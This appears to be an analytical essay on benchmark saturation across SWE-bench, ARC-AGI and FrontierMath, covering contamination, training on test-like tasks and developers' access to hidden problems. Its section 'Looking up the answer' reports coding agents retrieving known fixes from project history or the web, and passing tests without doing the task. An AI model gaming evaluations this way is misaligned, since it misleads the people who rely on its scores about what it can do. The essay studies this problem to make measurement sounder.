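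Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted 8,686 of the tasks. Yang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate 5,016 of the successful attempts, and its score on Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. By the first section's formula, with a slope of 4, that is a gain of 0.56 units, or about a year of progress by the best models. Practice on MMLU and GSM8K produced gains equal to only a few months of progress. The effect is probably larger here because a model that has only answered questions has a lot to learn about searching through a project and testing a fix. Some of the gain may also be general ability that Qwen learned by imitating a stronger model.

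The artificial bugs did not need to look much like SWE-bench's. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on bugs made by undoing pull requests, which most resemble SWE-bench's, scored 9.2%. A model trained on automatically altered code scored 8.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on the project being tested seemed to help more. Extra training on the mathematics library SymPy raised the model's score on 22 SymPy tasks from 33.3% to 42.4%, or about two more tasks.

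Later collections drew on many more repositories. *SWE-Dev* (2025) describes 38,000 training tasks from 4,413 repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) started from 6 million pull requests in 23,000 repositories and closely followed SWE-bench's task format.

### Gains and losses on other coding tests

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that other teams had trained for SWE-bench. They wrote three tests based on Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. They also used recent puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems. The table shows how many percentage points each of the five larger models gained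 or lost compared with the model it started from.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B (trained on SWE-smith) | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
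| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Across all seven models, scores on the other tests rose in ten cases and fell in 18. So even within Django, a model that gained 30 points on SWE-bench did not get better at repairing a function.

However, these tests required a single answer without tools, while the models had trained to work in many steps. OpenHands LM and one of the smaller models also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which explains part of their large losses. Six of the seven models improved at writing a missing function. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that training on repository tasks transferred much better, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, by over 29 points. The model's scores in mathematics and science also rose, while its MMLU score hardly changed.

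The best evidence of transfer comes from tests that, like SWE-bench, involve using tools. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. A patch that passed three of 12 new checks earned a reward of 0.25, but one that broke any existing function earned nothing. The table shows results on five separate sets of tasks.

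| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers had collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon came out, so nobody could have written them to match those tests. The combined gain on these three was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although each result comes from a single run. The gain was smallest on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with the same format, where it should have been largest if the training had mainly taught that format. Kimi may have gained less there partly because it had already been trained on this kind of task.

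Before training, Kimi's failed attempts on DeepSWE often came close to passing. The median failed patch passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, Kimi met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to check its work against the whole specification, a habit that is useful on any programming job. They work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that the tasks are valuable.

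These findings are compatible with Shibaev and colleagues' results. Practice seems to carry over to other long tasks with tools, much as it did for TerminalHorizon, and far less to writing code in a single reply. The training method may matter too. DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven models that improved on most of the other tests, had also learned by reinforcement learning. (It is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.)

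### Unfair tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI dropped Verified because it believed the last few points no longer measured coding ability. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

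The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

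A flawed test can reveal that a model has seen the answer. Suppose a test requires the name `get_annotation`. A programmer who had never seen the fix would choose that name one time in 50, while a model that remembered the fix would always use it. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model had seen the fix by 50. A pass on a fair test is only weak evidence of exposure, because a good programmer would pass anyway.

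GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the release notes.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given little more than a problem's identifier. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many problems they had seen or how much that exposure raised their scores.

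The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record rose in its last six months. Exposure could explain that rise, but it is much less likely to explain the tens of points gained before then. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on issues resolved before and after the start of that year, which suggests that memory contributed little to scores at first.

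### SWE-bench Pro goes the same way

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released, as a replacement. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Many require changes to several files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

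OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete solutions. The agents' review found this problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers' review found it in 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of all tasks had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75% to 77%. The record of 80.3% therefore includes at least 26 to 37 tasks that should have been very hard to pass honestly. This estimate is rough, because reviewers could give a task several labels and a model can sometimes guess a missing detail from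 the surrounding code.

OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But a model can also find the answer during the test.

### Looking up the answer

Every SWE-bench task comes from a problem that someone has already solved, so the fix may be on the internet or in the project's later history. The coding company Cursor checked how often models looked up the fix, and Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved it in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed.

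When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had previously looked up the answer for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%). If both figures come from the same run, it could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without doing so. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points.

Newer models looked up answers more often than older ones, so this artefact could help to make benchmarks fall faster. Like Cursor, the analysis company Artificial Analysis noticed the problem. It had already removed Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Weaknesses in scoring software can also let an agent pass some coding benchmarks without doing the task.

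### Patches that pass but maintainers would reject

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would accept AI agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR used their reviews of human-written patches to adjust for inconsistency in their judgements.

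The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the problem. METR points out that a human programmer could have revised a rejected patch after hearing the objections, while the agents had only one attempt.

Stricter automatic tests also lower scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding tests that catch faulty patches. The added tests reduced the average score by 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 points on part of Pro.

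These results mean that scores overstate how much usable work the agents did, but not necessarily how fast the agents improved. If maintainers would always have accepted half of the passing patches, a rise in scores from 30% to 60% would mean a rise in acceptable patches from 15% to 30%, which is still a doubling. METR did find signs that quality, as judged by maintainers, was improving more slowly than test scores, but it considers this finding weaker.

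### Scores on newly written tasks

New tasks offer a better check because there is no earlier fix to remember or look up. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE, released in May 2026, involve adding original features to 91 existing projects. The reference solutions add 668 lines on average, about 20 times as many as the average change in SWE-bench. In September 2026, developers reported scores between 67% and 75% for four leading models. Three years earlier, Claude 2 solved only one in 50 much smaller tasks, so the improvement on real programming work is large. Developers may have trained their models on similar tasks by September, but they could not have used fixes from the projects' history.

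Before Mehta and colleagues' extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 60.1% on SWE-bench Pro and 31.0% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks are much bigger, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of targeting a benchmark. The same limitation applies to results on FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding-agent company Cognition. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on FrontierCode's widest set of tasks and 13.4% on its hardest, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*.

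Results in other programming languages are another partial check, since most of the practice tasks described above are in Python. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the easy Python issues with one harness, but only between 7% and 32% of the easy issues in each of seven other languages. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a model trained mainly on Python scored 55.7% on Verified and 30.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Adding a first stage of training on 300,000 recorded attempts, most of them also in Python, improved its results in other languages. The gap between languages therefore comes partly from practice, but models may also be better at Python in general.

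### How much of the rise was capability?

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is 0.65 units on the first section's scale with a slope of 4. Over the same period, Ho and colleagues' long-run trend predicts a gain of 0.37 units in general capability, and their faster trend since April 2024 predicts 0.46. General capability would then account for roughly 55% to 70% of the rise, leaving 0.19 to 0.28 units for everything else.

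Looking up answers could explain all of that gap. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Cursor blocked access to the answers, which corresponds to 0.23 units. If so, extra practice on SWE-bench's format explains little of the gap, perhaps because developers had already done most of that practice on Verified. Practice probably mattered more in 2024 and 2025, when training on a few thousand examples could raise a model's score from 7% to 40%.

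The division depends heavily on the assumed slope. If the tasks in Pro were more alike in difficulty and the slope were 7, long-run growth in capability would explain the whole rise. Cursor also measured a different model from the one that scored 80.3%, and probably used a different harness. But Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% without access to the answers, about 50 points above the best score eight months before the record. Even if half of that gain came from memorised fixes and practice on the format, the rest would be a large improvement for about a year or less of development.

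## ARC-AGI before and after prize money and laboratory attention

The ARC-AGI puzzles are close to a natural experiment on whether attention makes benchmarks fall faster. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, produced the second and third. For more than four years, the prizes were small and the big laboratories showed little interest. Then the foundation offered a million dollars, and the laboratories began announcing their scores. The first version lasted about five years, and its successors fell much faster.

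### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each task has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

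ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. A task might require counting the holes in each shape and then looking up the matching colour in a key at the edge of the grid. People need about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The third version consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what the keys do, what the guards do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

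The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the foundation stops the run at that point. A system that beats the person can earn slightly more than 100% on a level. Later levels count for more.

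### Scores and attention since 2019

The first table lists some of the leading scores on hidden tasks. Contestants' systems run offline on a fully private set. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, where tasks could leak, so the foundation tests them on a separate "semi-private" set.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 20% |
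| ARC-AGI-1 | End of 2023 | MindsAI, a contest team | 33% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2024 | MindsAI | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% (87.5% with more compute) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | Released version of o3 | 2.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
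| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The second table shows how attention changed.

| Year | Prize money | Teams | Papers entered | Attention from developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
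| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | No paper prize | Little |
| 2022 and 2023 | $100,000 each year | Not reported | No paper prize | Little |
| 2024 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 47 | OpenAI features the test when it announces o3 in December |
| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | 90 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all report scores |
| 2026 | $2 million for two contests | Still running | Still running | OpenAI features ARC-AGI-3 when it launches Astra |

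Attention to ARC-AGI was already growing before the o3 announcement. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least seven organisations with over $1 million in funding were trying to solve the benchmark, and that several large companies had started internal projects.

### Why so little happened before 2024

The best score rose by only 13 points between the 2020 contest and the end of 2023. Chollet and colleagues think progress was slow because the field was making models bigger without making them better at unfamiliar problems. General-purpose models did score poorly, with GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

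But the same report suggests that more effort would have helped. The 2020 winner used program search, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the examples. It solved 20% of the private tasks, while all the 2020 entries combined solved 49%. A later contestant reached 40% with the same general approach, which doesn't depend on language models. Low attention therefore probably explains some of the slow progress.

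The foundation launched its prize in June 2024 because AI systems were doing so badly. That makes it less likely, at least in this case, that progress attracted the effort instead of effort producing the progress. MindsAI's score then rose more in one contest than the record had in the previous three years.

### How the 2024 contestants raised their scores

One method was program search with a language model. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. His software ran them on the examples, and GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising ones. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. On the first section's logistic scale with a slope of 4, that is a gain of 0.67 units, or more than a year of progress by the best models. The model itself had not changed, but the search used far more computation.

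Test-time training goes further and changes the model during the test:

1. The software makes many variants of a puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours.
2. It briefly fine-tunes the model on these variants.
3. The adapted model predicts the missing grid.

The ARChitects, who won first prize with 53.5%, also preferred answers that stayed the same across variants. No system that predicted grids directly without test-time training scored above 11%.

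Both methods adapt to each puzzle, but contestants also trained their models in advance on synthetic puzzles. The public training set has only 400 tasks, so one research group released 400,000 similar ones. Another researcher wrote programs that could generate unlimited new examples of the 400. This preparation is training on the test task, and testing on hidden tasks can't detect it.

By December 2024, a large combination of contest entries could score 81% on the private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This was close to the 85% needed for the grand prize. The entries were purpose-built, but they also benefited from general progress, since many started from open language models that did not exist in 2020.

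Some of the gain could have been adaptive overfitting. The private set had only 100 tasks, and contestants had received about 10,000 scores on it over four competitions. Even if every system had been fixed before any scores were released, the formula in the ImageNet section would allow an error of 25 points. The best system on the semi-private set scored 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects scored on the private set. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because the semi-private system could use about 1,000 times as much computation. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation increased each hidden set to 120 tasks and stopped showing contestants their private scores during the competition.

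### What OpenAI disclosed about o3

OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024 was probably the first by a major developer to feature ARC-AGI. The preview model scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

OpenAI said it had trained this model on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set. The contest rules allow this, and an OpenAI researcher said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, so it couldn't say how much they had helped.

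Four months later, OpenAI released a different version of o3 and said it had not trained this one directly on ARC-AGI. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the 300 puzzles, because the released model also used less computation, had additional training for chat, and had probably seen some ARC puzzles on the web.

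Even if the whole drop from 75.7% to 53% came from leaving ARC puzzles out of training, the released model would still have made three-quarters of the gain from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7%, measured on the logistic scale. Direct training on ARC would then explain about a quarter of o3's advance, and the rest would most likely come from its ability to reason at length.

However, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general capability. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It can't write an email, but it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the released o3 at its low setting, though the tasks may have differed.

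### General models overtake the contestants

The released version of o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so the new version of the benchmark brought the field's scores back almost to zero. The 2025 contest was about as big as the 2024 contest. The winner, NVARC, combined test-time training with large numbers of synthetic puzzles and scored 24%.

In 2024, the winning contest entry beat OpenAI's general-purpose o1-preview by about 35 points on ARC-AGI-1. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, almost 14 points more than NVARC. It cost $2.20 per task by ARC Prize's count, compared with 20 cents for NVARC.

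Purpose-built software could still raise a general model's score considerably. Chollet and colleagues consider the main theme of 2025 to be the refinement loop, in which software has a model propose a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples, feeds the errors back and repeats. The company Poetiq used one to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Commercial models now do something similar internally. Gemini 3 Pro solved one easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's more thorough Deep Think version used 138,000 on it.

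Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Assuming a slope of 4 again, ARC-AGI-2 scores rose by 1.44 units in the 15 months from the released version of o3 to Opus 5. Ho and colleagues' long-run and faster trends predict 0.69 and 0.86 units of general progress over that time, or about half to three-fifths of the rise. The rest could come from targeting or from the assumed slope, since the faster trend would explain the whole rise if the slope were 7.

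### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

The foundation believes that developers have, by accident or on purpose, trained their models on enough ARC-like data to weaken the first two versions of the benchmark. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nonetheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

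This shows that Gemini had learned about ARC during training, but not that Google had targeted the test. The public puzzles and discussions of them have been online since 2019, so a model trained on web text could learn the colour code from them. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot quantify how much Gemini benefited.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the hidden tasks without seeing them. The model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, few hidden tasks would be entirely new to the model. The foundation has no direct evidence that any laboratory has done this on such a scale.

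Seeing ARC puzzles in training is evidently not enough for a model to do well on them. According to the same paper, the latest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they could not reason before answering, even though their training data had probably included the public tasks for years.

### ARC-AGI-3 and models that could not remember

To make this kind of preparation harder, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are more difficult and mostly work differently from the public ones. The official leaderboard is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but the foundation can't inspect a laboratory's training data.

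Contestants had worked on the format since July 2025, eight months before its release. The winner of a preview contest used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. At release, no leading general model reached 1% on the semi-private set.

Those low scores partly reflected the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

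The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

An earlier experiment supports that distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games, and the foundation then tried it on other games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another. With OpenAI's general settings, Astra scored 99.9% across all the semi-private games, so those settings can't have suited only a few of them. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores therefore probably comes from removing a handicap rather than from targeting.

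Those settings can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because both scores come from tests without them. The rise took just over five months, but on the logistic scale it would equal about two years of progress even at Ho and colleagues' faster rate. However, the logistic formula suits tests in which an answer is either right or wrong, and ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so grasping one more rule can raise its score for a level from zero to nearly 100%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

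Neither this jump nor the Duke experiment shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on similar games, though both had good reason to by then. The public demonstration games were easy to copy, and people and AI systems had played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### Counting from the start of serious effort

Each version of ARC-AGI seems to have lasted much less time after release than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months if you accept the Provider Adapter score.

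But most of the first version's life passed before anyone offered much money for beating it. o3 scored 87.5% only six months after the million-dollar prize launched. ARC-AGI-2 had a prize of that size from the start, and ARC-AGI-3 had a contest even before its release. Counted from the start of serious effort, the three versions lasted six, 16 and five months, which is not a steady decline. The versions differ in difficulty, so these figures can't prove that the pace stayed the same, but they suggest that much of the apparent speed-up since 2019 comes from serious effort starting earlier relative to each version's release.

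Attention alone would not have been enough in 2020, because contestants had no reasoning models and no capable open language models to fine-tune. A large prize might have got them to the 49% that their entries solved between them, but probably not to 87.5%. Reasoning models arrived in the same half-year as the prize and raised scores without contestants' help. With the same plain prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% and GPT-4o scored 5%.

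More contestants can't explain the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores either, because the number of teams hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The laboratories' effort may have grown a lot, but they don't publish how much they spend on particular tests.

A better control would be a puzzle test of the same age and difficulty that hardly anyone tried to beat. ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles about basic spatial ideas, would not serve this purpose well, because training a model on hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles also prepares it for ConceptARC. Its ConceptARC score could therefore rise because of effort aimed at ARC, even if nobody targeted ConceptARC.

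Commercial video games are a partial substitute. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, yet it finished Pokémon FireRed and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training cutoff. The model could evidently learn and plan over long games when it kept its memory, which fits the view that its score with the official harness understated its ability. However, OpenAI chose these examples, and there is a lot of advice online about Pokémon and the first Slay the Spire.

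## FrontierMath, its private problems and the laboratory with access

To make FrontierMath hard to target, mathematicians wrote new problems for it and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of the problems. If leaked answers made FrontierMath fall quickly, OpenAI's models should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the rest.

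### New problems with answers that are hard to guess

More than 70 mathematicians worked with Epoch AI on FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 as samples, leaving 290 and 48 private.

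Every problem has one definite answer, so a program can mark it. The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. The answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so guessing scores close to zero.

However, the model doesn't have to prove anything. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far tests of this kind measure reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. On Tier 4, the mathematician Jay Pantone accepted two solutions to his problems as valid, but said that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved another Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI allows models to search the literature, since the problems are not online.

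FrontierMath's reputation also made its fall look more surprising. The mathematician Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" when the benchmark came out in November 2024, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* notes that his description applied to the hardest quarter of the problems.

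### How OpenAI's access became known

Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

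Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a funder without explaining what OpenAI could see. In January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

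Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI owned the 300 original problems and had the solutions to all but 50, a held-out set that Epoch AI was still finalising. The held-out set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score, which came from a test OpenAI had run itself.

OpenAI's own scores could also be much higher than Epoch AI's. OpenAI reported 32% for the smaller model o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, so a model that had memorised the answers would have done well there too. The differences in test conditions listed in the first section are a likelier cause.

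By 2026, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the text and solutions of 28 problems, but neither for the 20 held-out ones. Withholding the text as well as the solutions gives better protection, because a developer that has only a problem's text can still ask its staff to solve it, or train a model on it without the solution, as Wang and Heckel did.

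Even the Tier 4 protection is imperfect, because Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website, which sent the text of the held-out problems through OpenAI's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the text.

### Accessible and held-out problems compared

Epoch AI has published results for three OpenAI models on both accessible and held-out problems. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

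| Model | Tiers | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11% ± 6) | 5 of 20 (25% ± 10) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18% ± 7) | 10 of 20 (50% ± 11) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25% ± 8) | 11 of 20 (55% ± 11) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52% ± 3) | 22 of 53 (42% ± 7) | 0.22 |

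Epoch AI gave no error margins for these comparisons, so the standard errors (±) and p-values here are calculated from the counts. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the counts are derived from published percentages. Each p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equally hard and access made no difference.

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. A model that had memorised the 28 accessible answers would have solved nearly all of those problems, but none of the three solved more than seven. Errors in the official answers would not have lowered such a model's score, because the marking program would have accepted the same wrong answers.

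The held-out problems probably just happen to be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. The three results can't show whether it does, because they all come from the same 48 problems. A better control would be the same comparison for a model from Google or Anthropic, which had no access to either group of problems, but none of Epoch AI's three posts includes one.

In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the accessible problems, though Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. Taken at face value, it would equal 0.10 units on the first section's scale with a slope of 4, or a little over two months of progress by the best models. The upper end of the 95% range, 25 points, would equal about six months. These results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit from access, but not with memorised answers being the main reason for the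 score.

Models from other developers weren't far behind either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 52.4% on Tiers 1 to 3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the same scale, that lead also amounts to about two months.

### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

The table shows how the best Tier 4 score rose. The technology site QbitAI reported the figures for July 2025 and September 2026.

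| Date | System | Private problems solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Not reported | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 (corrected set) | 97.6% |

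Google took the record in May 2026 without access to the private problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the system's answers, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. This is good evidence that a developer didn't need the correct answers to do well.

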